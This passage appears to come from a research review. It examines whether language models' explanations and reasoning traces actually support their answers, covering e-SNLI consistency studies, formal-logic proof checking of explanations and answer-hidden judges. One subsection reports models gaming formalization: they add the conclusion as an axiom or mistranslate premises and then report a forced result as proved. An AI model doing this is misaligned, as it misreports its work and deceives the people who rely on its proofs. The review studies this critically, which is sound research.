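In one of the printed outputs, the explanation fits a different label from the one the model gave. The premise is "A silhouette at the bottom of an escalator", and the hypothesis is that the silhouette is creeping out the children. The model answered "False, because the silhouette is not necessarily creeping out the children." This explanation means that the silhouette may or may not be creeping them out, so it supports "Neither", which is the correct label. Without the word "necessarily", the explanation would have supported "False", though nothing in the premise would have supported the explanation. In their later work on contradictory explanations,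 Camburu and colleagues list "X is not necessarily Y" as a typical pattern for neutral explanations in e-SNLI, and "X is not Y" as one for contradictions.

A judge could still accept the silhouette output, because people sometimes call a claim false when they mean that nobody has shown it to be true. Ye and Durrett do not report how they would have judged it. They attribute the output to GPT-3 and list it under explain-then-predict, although the answer comes before the explanation.

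### Reasoning or phrasing

Only three of the 250 e-SNLI explanations were inconsistent, a consistency rate of 98.8%. The count may be off by one, because the published figures imply 155 right labels, 247 consistent explanations and 155 outputs in which correctness and consistency matched, and no set of 250 outputs can produce all three. It is unclear whether InstructGPT reasoned well about the sentence pairs or just produced explanations that fit whatever label it had given.

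Good reasoning cannot fully explain this consistency, because 95 of the labels were wrong and more than 90 of those had consistent explanations. The model's explanations were consistent with wrong labels about as often as with right ones.

The format made this easy, because the label was already in the text when the model began its explanation, and 32 worked examples had shown it how people explain each label. Camburu and colleagues found that e-SNLI explanations largely follow patterns specific to the label, such as "X implies Y" for entailment and "just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral. When they ran a model trained on e-SNLI over the SNLI test set, all but 2.6% of its explanations contained a negation or one of the patterns on their list. A model that has learned the patterns can insert two phrases from the sentence pair into the pattern for its label without working out whether the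 label is right.

Another printed output shows that an explanation can contain very little and still entail the answer. Given a premise about two construction workers talking in a truck and the hypothesis "Two people are outside a truck", the model answered "True, because two people are outside a truck." The explanation only repeats the hypothesis, so anyone who accepts it will accept the hypothesis too.

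*RORA* (2024) calls such restatements label leakage and warns that an automatic evaluator can mistake them for good explanations because they make the label easier to predict. In the other output, the premise is about a dog running on grass and the hypothesis is that a dog is playing outside. The model answered "True" and explained that a dog playing outside implies that the dog is playing outside. This gives no reason to think that the dog is playing, but a lenient judge might accept it because it has the form "X implies Y".

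Explanations written before the label would be a better test, since the model would have no label to fit them to. Ye and Durrett did not annotate any such explanations for e-SNLI because InstructGPT was much less accurate when it explained first. Averaged over several sets of worked examples, it gave the right label 41.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it answered first.

The same weakness affects checks that use explanations to find wrong labels. In *EVADE* (2025), language models score from 0 to 1 how well each of their own explanations justifies an NLI label, and a label counts as an error if all its explanations score below a threshold. This check cannot catch a wrong label that has a well-phrased explanation, and nearly all of InstructGPT's wrong labels had one.

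### One set of examples, two judges

Ye and Durrett did the judging themselves. For HotpotQA, they both judged 100 of the explanation-first outputs for factuality and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also report a kappa of 0.84 for whether the answers were right, but none for consistency.

The missing figure matters because judging consistency takes more interpretation than judging factuality. Raw agreement would not have been a good substitute, because it can be high by chance. Two judges who each passed 91.2% of explanations at random would agree 84% of the time, or almost 98% of the time at the e-SNLI rate.

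Later studies of related judgements found varying levels of agreement between annotators. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), people judged whether the answers of models that process images and text were consistent with the models' reasoning. They agreed strongly with each other and found 70.8% of the answers consistent. In *Beg to Differ* (2025), agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.7 when they selected an answer but only 0.39 when they judged logical coherence.

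For each dataset and each order of answer and explanation, all the annotated outputs came from a single set of worked examples. When InstructGPT gave the explanation first on HotpotQA, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across five sets, and its consistency may have varied too.

### Crowdworkers' ratings of GPT-3

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, asked crowdworkers to rate explanations by the summer 2021 version of GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 the correct answer and asked only for the reason. In pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer, so they also told the workers to pretend every answer was correct. Ye and Durrett had no such safeguard, and 38% of InstructGPT's e-SNLI labels were wrong. A bias against explanations of wrong answers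 would have made their consistency rates too low.

Three workers rated each of 250 explanations for SNLI pairs and 250 for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question was whether the new information in the explanation was relevant to justifying the answer. On a scale from -1 (no) to 1 (yes), the average was 0.5 for CommonsenseQA and -0.1 for SNLI, so about 75% and 45% of the votes were "yes". Workers who said yes were then asked whether there was enough information to justify the answer, and usually said there was. All three workers found the explanation acceptable overall in 46.3% of CommonsenseQA cases and 31.5% of SNLI cases.

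The 45% for SNLI is far below the 98.8% that Ye and Durrett found for InstructGPT, but both the models and the question being asked were different. An explanation that repeats the hypothesis may entail the label even though it contains no new, relevant information.

The workers also disagreed about whether explanations supported the label. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.04 on SNLI and 0.45 on CommonsenseQA. It was -0.12 for the human-written e-SNLI explanations, so the low agreement was not specific to GPT-3's writing. Yet the same workers agreed fairly well (0.52) on whether GPT-3's SNLI explanations were acceptable overall. Across all the explanations they rated, acceptability correlated more strongly with grammar (0.31) than with support for the label (0.22).

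Wiegreffe and colleagues also had GPT-3 predict the answers itself, without explanations. It got 46% of the SNLI labels right, compared with 33% for random guessing. Ratings of how well its explanations supported the correct label averaged -0.2 for pairs it had labelled correctly and 0.1 for pairs it had got wrong, so GPT-3 explained the correct label no worse when it would have chosen another. On CommonsenseQA, support was lower for questions it had got wrong (0.3, compared with 0.7 for those it had got right), but overall acceptability was not.

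This suggests that phrasing, more than reasoning, accounts for the 98.8%, because it shows that a model can justify an NLI label it cannot work out itself. The evidence is indirect, though, because GPT-3 was explaining correct labels, and a wrong label may be harder to justify.

### Self-contradictory reasoning

Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, set out to measure how often a model's reasoning fails to support its answer. A 2024 revision covers GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus. They used 50 items from each of three datasets, WinoBias, WinoGender and WinoGrande, in which the model has to decide which of two people or things a word refers to. They counted an output as self-contradictory if it belonged to any of three types:

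- Type 1: every step of the reasoning is correct, but the answer is wrong.
- Type 2: at least one step is wrong, but the answer is right.
- Type 3: two steps contradict each other.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that were self-contradictory. The first number in each cell is for outputs that gave the answer before the reasoning, and the second is for outputs that gave the reasoning first.

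| Model and prompt | WinoBias | WinoGender | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 28, 34 | 60, 40 | 30, 16 |
| GPT-3.5, six examples | 32, 38 | 26, 22 | 18, 20 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 48, 46 | 42, 26 | 24, 30 |
| Mistral 7B, six examples | 50, 44 | 26, 32 | 26, 30 |
| Claude 3 Opus, no examples | 10, 64 | 12, 20 | 6, 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, six examples | 10, 8 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |

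Types 1 and 2 compare the reasoning with the correct answer, not with the model's answer, so these rates do not measure how often entailment fails. Type 1 comes closest, because steps that are all true cannot entail a false answer. In one example, a guard is a big fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". The model reasoned that the guard admires the writer's novels, but then answered that "he" is the guard.

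Type 2 includes many explanations that entail their answers. For example, given the sentence "The analyst walked to the cashier because she needed to make a deposit," the model assumed that the analyst had the deposit to make and concluded that "she" must be the analyst. Liu and colleagues class this reasoning as wrong because it begs the question, assuming what it should prove. But it still entails the answer, so it is consistent in Ye and Durrett's sense.

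In a larger annotation of GPT-3.5 on WinoBias, Liu and colleagues found self-contradictory outputs for 129 of 353 sentences that go against gender stereotypes (37%) and 196 of 353 that fit them (56%). Begging the question accounted for 67% of the self-contradictory outputs in the first group and 80% in the second. Excluding these cases would lower the rates to about 12% and 11%.

Most of Claude's 32 self-contradictory outputs on WinoBias (64%) must also be something other than true reasoning with a wrong answer (type 1). Claude answered 90% of the questions correctly, so at most 5 of the 32 could be type 1.

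The types also don't cover some failures of entailment. If a model makes a mistake in its reasoning, reaches one person as the answer and then wrongly names the other, the output is neither type 1 nor type 2. It counts as self-contradictory only if two of the reasoning steps contradict each other.

Two of the researchers did the annotation. They first labelled the same 200 outputs and reached an alpha of 0.89, so agreement on this kind of judgement can be high, but they had drawn up the categories themselves. When four computer science students labelled 150 outputs using written definitions and six examples of each category, their average F1 score against the researchers' labels was 0.667. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses cases or flags too many. Ye and Durrett also applied their own definition and did not test whether outsiders would apply it the same way.

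## Formal logic applied to explanations

Translating an explanation into formal logic exposes the gaps that readers fill from common knowledge. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) did this in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* for human-written explanations from e-SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, WorldTree and QASC. The answer did not logically follow from more than half of the explanations they examined.

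### Explanation Entailment Verification

Their method, Explanation Entailment Verification, has three steps, all carried out by people:

1. State the problem as a set of premises and one conclusion. For a sentence pair from e-SNLI, the premises are the original premise and the explanation, and the conclusion is the hypothesis. For a multiple-choice question, the premises are the explanation and any background in the question. The conclusion is the question turned into a statement, with the correct answer filled in.
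2. Translate the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language that can express "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some".
3. Decide whether the premises entail the conclusion, and put the explanation in one of five classes.

The classes are:

- Valid and non-redundant: the conclusion follows, and the proof needs every premise.
- Valid but redundant: the conclusion follows, but the proof does not need every premise.
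- Missing plausible premise: the conclusion does not follow, but would if someone added a reasonable premise.
- Logical error: the conclusion does not follow, apparently because the writer confused "some" with "all" or "and" with "or", or reversed an "if".
- No discernible argument: the conclusion does not follow, and the annotator sees neither a simple error nor an obvious premise to add.

For NLI, the test is whether the premise p and the explanation E together entail the hypothesis h, written p ∪ E ⊨ h. If the premise alone entails the hypothesis, the argument is valid whatever the explanation adds. In one pair, the premise is that four people are bandaging a head wound, and the hypothesis is that people are bandaging an injured head. The explanation only repeats this, and the argument counts as valid but redundant.

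### The bean plants

One WorldTree question is about students who are studying bean plants. It asks which trait is not affected by changes in the environment: leaf colour, seed type, bean production or plant height. The correct answer is seed type. The explanation amounts to this:

1. A plant's seed type is an inherited characteristic.
2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones.
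3. An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
4. A plant is an organism.
5. A bean plant is a plant.
6. "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

Most readers would accept this, but the answer doesn't follow. The third sentence leaves open whether the environment affects inherited characteristics too. Simplified, its translation for any characteristic w is

acquired(w) → affects(environment, w)

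and the argument needs the reverse,

affects(environment, w) → acquired(w)

which means that the environment affects only acquired characteristics. Valentino and colleagues allow this reading, because general statements in ordinary language are often vague about the direction of an implication. Even then the argument fails, because the question is about changes in the environment and the third sentence is about the environment itself. A further premise is missing: if a change in an organism's environment affects a characteristic, then the environment affects that characteristic.

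The proof is valid with this premise. Suppose a change in a bean plant's environment affected its seed type. Then the environment would affect its seed type, so seed type would be an acquired characteristic. But seed type is inherited, and no inherited characteristic is acquired, so no change in the environment affects it.

The annotators classed the explanation as missing a plausible premise. They could have classed it as a logical error, since that class includes reversing an implication and the third sentence works only if its implication is reversed. Although formal logic is exact, someone still has to decide how charitably to translate an explanation into it.

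### Results for explanations written by people

The table gives the percentage of explanations in each class.

| Class | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 31.37 | 17.65 | 12.24 | 20.42 |
| Valid but redundant | 31.37 | 7.84 | 26.53 | 21.91 |
| Missing plausible premise | 17.65 | 21.57 | 38.78 | 26.00 |
| Logical error | 9.80 | 17.65 | 6.12 | 11.19 |
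| No discernible argument | 9.80 | 35.29 | 16.33 | 20.47 |
| All valid | 62.74 | 25.49 | 38.77 | 42.33 |

The paper's running text gives different totals for QASC and e-SNLI, but these are the ones that the classes add up to.

Half of the valid e-SNLI arguments were redundant, often because the premise already contained the words of the hypothesis. The e-SNLI sample included only pairs labelled "entailment", so the figures don't cover explanations for "neutral" or "contradiction". QASC limits its explanations to two sentences from a fixed collection, which may be why so many of them contained no identifiable argument. WorldTree explanations average six sentences and had the fewest logical errors but the most missing premises.

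The paper mentions 100 examples per dataset, but the samples were probably smaller, because the percentages match whole-number counts out of 49 for WorldTree and 51 for e-SNLI and QASC. With so few examples, each rate of valid arguments has a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points. The gap between e-SNLI and QASC is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between WorldTree and QASC could be.

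The two annotators chose the same class 70% of the time on WorldTree and QASC and 75% on e-SNLI, based on an overlap of 20 examples. These rates are not corrected for chance, and both annotators were researchers in the field. Using formal logic did not eliminate disagreement, because annotators still had to decide what a sentence meant and which missing premises were plausible.

### Explanations that leave rival answers open

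An explanation can entail its answer without ruling out the others. Valentino and colleagues asked the annotators to mark questions that had more than one plausible answer and whose explanation gave no reason to prefer the correct one. The annotators marked 26.53% of the WorldTree sample and 49.02% of the QASC sample.

In a QASC question about what plants require for reproduction, the correct answer is "animals", and the other options include energy, nutrients and sunlight. The explanation is that plants require seed dispersal to reproduce and animals probably disperse the seeds. The annotators found no discernible argument in it, but even a valid proof that plants need animals would not show that plants can reproduce without energy. QASC's wrong options came from an automatic procedure meant to make the questions harder for models, which sometimes produced options that were also right.

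In multiple-choice questions, an explanation that entails its answer may still be a poor reason for choosing it. This problem cannot arise on SYNTH, where only one person in the passage fits the question, or in NLI, where the three labels exclude each other.

### Unstated premises

A model that imitates human-written explanations, whether from its prompt or its training data, will also leave out premises and so fail many strict checks. InstructGPT's 98.8% consistency on e-SNLI, judged by reading, is compatible with the finding that only 62.74% of human explanations sampled from the same dataset were part of a valid argument.

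Explanations normally leave some premises out. Valentino and colleagues attribute the gaps to people's tendency to take shared knowledge for granted, and an explanation that stated everything would obscure the one fact the reader lacked. *PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives an e-SNLI example in which an infant is crying in a crib and the hypothesis is that a baby is unhappy. The explanation, that a crying infant can be assumed to be unhappy, failed the formal check until a model added "An infant is a type of baby". That failure is not evidence about the quality of the reasoning, because no reader needs to be told that an infant is a baby.

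But an unstated premise can also hide an error. The bean-plant argument needs the claim that the environment affects only acquired characteristics, which is false because plant height is partly inherited and the environment affects it too. If the premise that plant height is inherited were added, the same proof would show that changes in the environment don't affect height, which is wrong according to the question. Because the original explanation doesn't state the false claim, a reader can accept the explanation without considering it.

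A worse error appears in QASC, where a question asks which group of animals chordates belong to and the answer marked correct is "vertebrates". According to the explanation, chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system. The annotators classed this as a logical error because two groups can share a feature without one belonging to the other. The answer is also wrong, since vertebrates are a subgroup of chordates. Making the argument valid would require stating a premise such as "every animal with a closed circulatory system is a vertebrate", which is easy to recognise as false because earthworms have one.

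Strict checks are therefore most useful when they produce the missing premise so that someone can judge it, because a verdict of "invalid" alone doesn't distinguish the crying infant example from the chordates example.

### Proving, failing and revising

Translating by hand is slow and takes trained people. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, handed the translation to a language model and the checking to Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies formal proofs. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, also revises explanations that fail. It works in a loop:

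1. Formalise. The model translates each sentence of the explanation into an axiom, a statement that Isabelle takes as given. It translates the premise into an assumption and the hypothesis into a theorem to prove. If Isabelle reports syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, the model gets up to three attempts to correct them.
2. Prove. The model sketches in English how the hypothesis follows, then writes the sketch as a formal proof, which Isabelle checks step by step.
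3. Read the failure. If the proof fails, the system finds the first step that failed and the sentences that step used.
4. Revise. The system removes sentences that the proof does not need, the model rewrites or adds others, and the loop starts again, for up to ten rounds.

Some explanations pass at once. In one e-SNLI pair, a woman is playing a violin and the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation "A violin is an instrument" becomes the axiom

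∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x))

and the proof only has to replace "violin" with "instrument".

Another pair took two revisions. The premise was that a woman sitting in a chair peruses a photo album, and the hypothesis was that there is a lady with a book. The original explanation was that the lady is looking through a photo album, which is a type of book. The model first rewrote this as two sentences, one stating that a woman can be called a lady and the other that a photo album is a type of book. Isabelle still found no proof, because neither sentence connected perusing an album with being "with" a book. The model then added that a woman who is perusing a photo album is with a book, and the proof succeeded.

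That last sentence is true, but the proof depends almost entirely on it. A sentence of the form "if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis" would make any pair valid, even one with the wrong label, and Isabelle does not check whether axioms are true. Quan and colleagues used only hypotheses that did follow and answers that were correct, so their experiments do not show how often this would happen.

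Human reviewers checked the revised explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for false statements and found none on e-SNLI or WorldTree. On QASC, 2.27% of GPT-3.5's revised explanations and 1.82% of GPT-4's contained a false statement, which is consistent with a single explanation from each model. One of the false statements was that all tetrapods are defined to have four limbs, but snakes are tetrapods and have none.

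### Validity before and after revision

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, built a successor, Faithful-Refiner. It has the model analyse the grammar of each sentence before translating it, and adds checks for wrong quantifiers ("all" where "some" is meant) and for contradictory axioms, from which any hypothesis could be proved. To detect contradictions, the system replaces the hypothesis with "False" and checks whether Isabelle can prove it. When a proof fails, the system extracts "if" relations from the explanation, derives further ones from them, and uses both to plan a new proof.

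For each dataset, the table gives the percentage of 100 explanations that Isabelle verified before any revision and after at most ten rounds of revision. The first row comes from the 2024 paper and the others from the 2025 paper.

| System and model | e-SNLI: before, after | QASC: before, after | WorldTree: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36, 84 | 12, 55 | 2, 37 |
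| Explanation-Refiner, Llama 3.1 70B | 23, 51 | 4, 18 | 2, 15 |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o-mini | 13, 30 | 3, 20 | 0, 4 |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o | 31, 71 | 4, 26 | 2, 13 |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25, 69 | 4, 38 | 3, 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner, Llama 3.1 70B | 36, 78 | 11, 68 | 6, 52 |
| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o-mini | 32, 77 | 12, 71 | 5, 47 |
| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o | 39, 89 | 10, 79 | 9, 56 |
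| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41, 95 | 17, 90 | 7, 73 |

People wrote the original explanations, so the "before" figures do not measure how often models' explanations entail their answers. They are also a poor measure of the human explanations. In the 2025 experiments, the verified share of the same 100 e-SNLI explanations ranged from 13% to 41%, depending on the system and the model that translated them. On WorldTree, no combination verified more than 9%, whereas the 2021 annotators had found 38.77% of their sample valid. The samples may differ and the annotators read charitably, but much of the gap must come from failed translations and proofs. Quan and colleagues found that low starting rates often resulted from syntax errors. When they used GPT-4 for the translation and Llama 2 for the rest, the share of e-SNLI explanations that passed after revision rose from 7% to 65%.

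The "after" figures measure how well a model can rewrite an explanation until a proof succeeds. They are useful to someone who wants valid explanations, but if a model needs five attempts and an error report from Isabelle, its eventual success is not evidence that its first explanation entailed its answer.

An explanation can also be complete in one logic but missing a premise in another. Most people would infer from "you are obliged to submit the assignment" that you are permitted to submit it. First-order logic needs an extra premise for this inference, but the modal logic KD, which has symbols for obligation and permission, includes the rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested four logics on 103 problems, many of them about medical ethics. GPT-4o reached valid explanations for 77.67% of the problems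 with KD, the highest rate, and both models tested did worst with first-order logic. But first-order logic did best on commonsense problems.

### Checking reasoning that a model wrote

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks models' own reasoning one step at a time. It translates each step into logic and uses a solver, a program that tests whether formulas can be true together, to check whether the step follows from what came before. If the step doesn't follow, a language model searches for a supporting premise in the question, a source document or common sense. A step fails if it contradicts earlier statements, or if the model can't translate it or find a suitable premise for it.

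In Feng and colleagues' example, the reasoning goes from Charlie being born in 2005 to Charlie being at most 18 in 2023. The second step does not follow until VeriCoT adds the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The Atzerodt explanation left out the same kind of rule.

The example also shows that formulas are easy to misjudge. Feng and colleagues write that if the reasoning had said "Charlie is at most 15", the system would have reported a contradiction with the added rule. But the rule sets only an upper limit of 18, which is consistent with "at most 15" but does not imply it, so the solver would find the step unsupported instead.

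The table compares VeriCoT with a version of VeriCoT that does not supply premises and with Explanation-Refiner. Explanation-Refiner was adapted to treat the reasoning as the explanation and the model's own answer as the hypothesis. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ProofWriter contains small sets of artificial facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and SARA contains tax-law cases. The figures are percentages, and the first three rows give the share of outputs that passed.

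| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner | 14.8 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| VeriCoT without supplied premises | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| VeriCoT | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| Right answers | 75.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |

The Explanation-Refiner row is the nearest thing here to a strict version of Ye and Durrett's test, and almost everything fails it. Supplying premises raised VeriCoT's pass rate by between 14 and 42 points without changing the reasoning, so many of the failures were gaps that common knowledge or the source could fill. The low pass rate therefore doesn't show that Claude's reasoning almost never supported its answers. A language model judge rated 84% to 93% of the added commonsense premises acceptable, but only 77% to 81% necessary.

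Even with this help, most outputs failed. The most common reason was that VeriCoT found no adequate support for a step. Presumably, some of these steps were badly reasoned and others relied on premises that the system failed to find, but the pass rate alone does not distinguish the two.

Feng and colleagues then gave Claude the error reports and had it revise its reasoning. The pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, pass rates rose by 8 to 10 points, but accuracy rose by less than 2.

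### Errors in the translation

A prover checks the formulas, not the sentences they were translated from. *ForEx* (2026) notes that in Lean, another proof-checking program, an accepted proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises as encoded. Researchers call an accurate translation "faithful", which is separate from whether an explanation reports what led a model to its answer.

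Quan and colleagues counted translation errors by hand in samples of 100. With Explanation-Refiner and DeepSeek-V3 on WorldTree, 44% of translations had variable errors, 23% had implication errors and 31% had quantifier errors. Isabelle can detect the variable errors but not the other two, so an explanation can pass because the model translated "some" as "all".

Validity rates can rise as translations get worse. When Quan and colleagues removed the quantifier check from Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3's final validity rate on QASC rose from 90% to 93%, although 35% of the sampled translations now had quantifier errors. Their automatic measure of translation accuracy is also lenient. It turns the formula back into English and scores its similarity to the original sentence. For "The boy is inside of the building", a formula that included a building but left out the fact that the boy was inside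 it still scored 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a complete one.

A model that both translates a problem into formal logic and writes the proof can mistranslate a premise to make the proof work. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems written in English. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, they mostly reported failure rather than forcing a proof, even when the prompt specified which answer to prove.

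When the models had to finish the translation before proving the theorem, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages reveals these added axioms. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated premises in the first stage, which the comparison can't detect.

In one problem, the premises say where a competitor won and where an event took place, and the conclusion is that the competitor won at that event. The proof needs a rule that whoever won in the place where an event was held won at that event. GPT-5 translated the premises correctly, could not prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, though it then reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated "won in that place" as "won at that event". Its reasoning trace contains a remark that this reading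 would make the theorem trivial, but the model used it anyway and reported the conclusion as proved. Neither proof presented the missing rule for a reader to accept or reject, and the rule can fail because one place can host several events.

Some translations also contain assumptions that show no sign of being added on purpose. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found translated legal texts with axioms, such as assumptions about harm, that had no basis in the source. The system in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) retries a translation when the prover's verdict contradicts the known correct label. This can fix bad translations, but it also favours any translation that gives the expected verdict.

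Repeated revision can damage a correct translation. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash translate e-SNLI problems into Isabelle and revise the results. Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the final versions, but only 63.3% were both accepted and judged faithful to the source by a language model. Acceptance seems to mean that the text was well formed, not that the hypothesis was proved, because one of the prompts let the model leave the proof unfinished. The 63.3% is also uncertain, since the judge agreed with human annotators only 70.2% of the time on this dataset.

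In the problems that people annotated, revision fixed 16% of the translations and broke 8%. All the broken translations had been correct, but one of the system's own checks wrongly rejected them and sent them for revision. In another e-SNLI problem, Xu and colleagues traced the damage to a single revision. The model had been told to repair the chain of reasoning, and it added the premise that someone was human. The source did not say this, but the judge that compared each statement with the source accepted it.

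## Newer models judged with the answer hidden

A judge who can see the answer may think an explanation supports it when the explanation offers very little support. Hiding the answer prevents this. The judge gets the question, the options and the model's reasoning trace with the final answer cut off, and picks the option the trace supports. If the judge picks a different option from the model, or can't pick one, the trace does not support the model's answer. Like the SYNTH rule, this test doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it also works on long traces that a model writes in its own words.

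Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, in *Beg to Differ*, applied the method to about 65,000 traces from newer open-weight models. A language model did nearly all the judging.

### A question about population growth

One of their questions asks where the greatest rate of population growth has taken place. The options are:

- A: in Africa, the poorest region, with the lowest economic growth
- B: in Asia, the poorest region, with steady economic growth
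- C: in Asia, the poorest region, with the lowest economic growth
- D: in Africa, the poorest region, with steady economic growth

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B answered in Ukrainian, and another model translated the trace into English. In the trace, Qwen rejects A because African economies have grown significantly, rejects B and C because Asia is not the poorest region, and chooses D. The output is consistent because a person who read the trace without its last line would say that it supports D.

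The judge model picked A, explaining that the trace describes Africa as the poorest region and as having significant economic growth. But the trace gives that growth as its reason for rejecting A. If the judge's pick were compared with the answer D, this mistake would make a consistent output count as inconsistent. Ovalle and colleagues use the example to illustrate a different fault, that the trace gives no data for its claim about Africa's population.

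The judge did better in another of their examples. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was asked what fraction of the world's population lived in low-income countries in 1997. In its trace, the model wrote that the fraction may be over 40%, that one could choose "40% or 55%", and that more data is needed. The judge chose "Unknown", an extra option for traces that don't clearly favour any answer.

### Rates in six languages

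The questions came from GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many languages, and covered subjects such as history, geography and politics. Ovalle and colleagues list six models, but two of them are Qwen3-32B with its "thinking" mode on and off. In thinking mode, the model writes a longer trace before it responds. All the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The trace inconsistency rate is the percentage of traces that do not support the model's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

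| Model | English | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic | Ukrainian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.61 | 3.99 | 6.87 | 6.12 | 3.71 | 12.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 | 4.24 | 6.92 | 5.94 | 4.91 | 11.72 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 2.16 | 2.28 | 4.44 | 4.04 | 2.28 | 9.81 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.91 | 1.71 | 3.23 | 3.15 | 2.38 | 8.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.11 | 3.50 | 7.96 | 4.51 | 3.75 | 9.63 |
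| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.96 | 2.64 | 7.80 | 5.77 | 4.46 | 13.30 |

Turning thinking on lowered the rate in every language except Ukrainian, where it rose slightly. Qwen3-32B also answered more accurately with thinking on, but that doesn't explain the whole drop in the rate. In English, the rate fell among both right answers (from 1.16% to 0.57%) and wrong ones (from 8.88% to 3.40%).

Traces failed to support the model's answer far more often when the answer was wrong. In English, this happened for 3.40% to 12.89% of wrong answers, depending on the model, and 0.57% to 2.03% of right ones. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that such inconsistency could be a warning sign of uncertainty.

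They also conclude that the alphabet matters, because languages in non-Latin scripts had about twice the inconsistency rate of English and Spanish. Most of the support for this comes from Korean. Ukrainian, which uses Cyrillic, had rates close to those of Spanish. Without Korean, the non-Latin average was only 1.6 to 1.7 times the English and Spanish average in four of the six rows.

The Korean rates look suspicious. When models correctly answered Korean questions on world history, the judge found that 44% to 51% of their traces did not support the answer. In English, the rate for that subject was at most 1.42%. The tables list eleven subjects. If each had supplied the same number of right answers, world history would account for about 4.5 percentage points of Qwen3-32B's 7.32% rate among right answers in Korean with thinking off. Among wrong answers, Korean rates were not much higher than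 Hindi ones.

Models that reason normally about Korean politics and geography are unlikely to reason incoherently in half of their correct answers on world history. A fault in the data is a more plausible explanation. For example, if the Korean and English versions of some questions listed their options in different orders, the judge could understand a trace perfectly and still report the wrong letter.

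### What the judge knew

The judge was Llama 4 Scout, one of the models under test. To check it, Ovalle and colleagues had pairs of people read some of the cut traces and pick an option or mark the trace as inconclusive. On the 24 traces where both people agreed, the judge made the same choice 15 times (62.5%).

That is hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. The judge disagreed with people about what a trace supported in nine cases out of 24, yet in English it disagreed with the models' own answers in only about one case out of 40. The 24 traces may have been unusually difficult. People may also have marked weak traces as inconclusive where the judge picked an option, since its instructions were to infer the most likely option even if the trace's support was "weak, confused, ambiguous, or based on assumptions". In that case, people would have found more inconsistency than the judge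 did.

The published rates may also leave out inconclusive traces, which count as inconsistent under the definition. Ovalle and colleagues kept only cases in which "the model returned a valid letter prediction, A-D". If "the model" means the judge, they dropped every trace for which the judge's answer was "Unknown", including the one about the World Bank's income figures, and the true rates are higher.

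A more basic problem is that the judge, Llama 4 Scout, could answer many of the questions without reading the trace. It got 87% of the English questions right when it took the test itself. Suppose every trace supported its answer, but the judge ignored the trace 15% of the time and answered from its own knowledge. Suppose also that the judge's own answers matched 93% of the tested model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The judge would then mark about 1% of right answers (0.15 × 7%) and 9% of wrong ones (0.15 × 60%) as inconsistent. The actual English figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 1.81% and 10.57%.

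These assumptions are invented, but they show that a judge's own knowledge could produce most of the gap between right and wrong answers. To test for this, researchers could give the judge the questions without the traces and see how often it still picks the tested model's answer. They could also use made-up facts, as SYNTH does.

Translation is another source of error for the other five languages, because the judge read English versions produced by Cohere's Command R+. A native Spanish speaker checked 30 translated traces and found errors in two. The check did not cover Korean, where the rates were highest.

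### Scanning transcripts for conflicts

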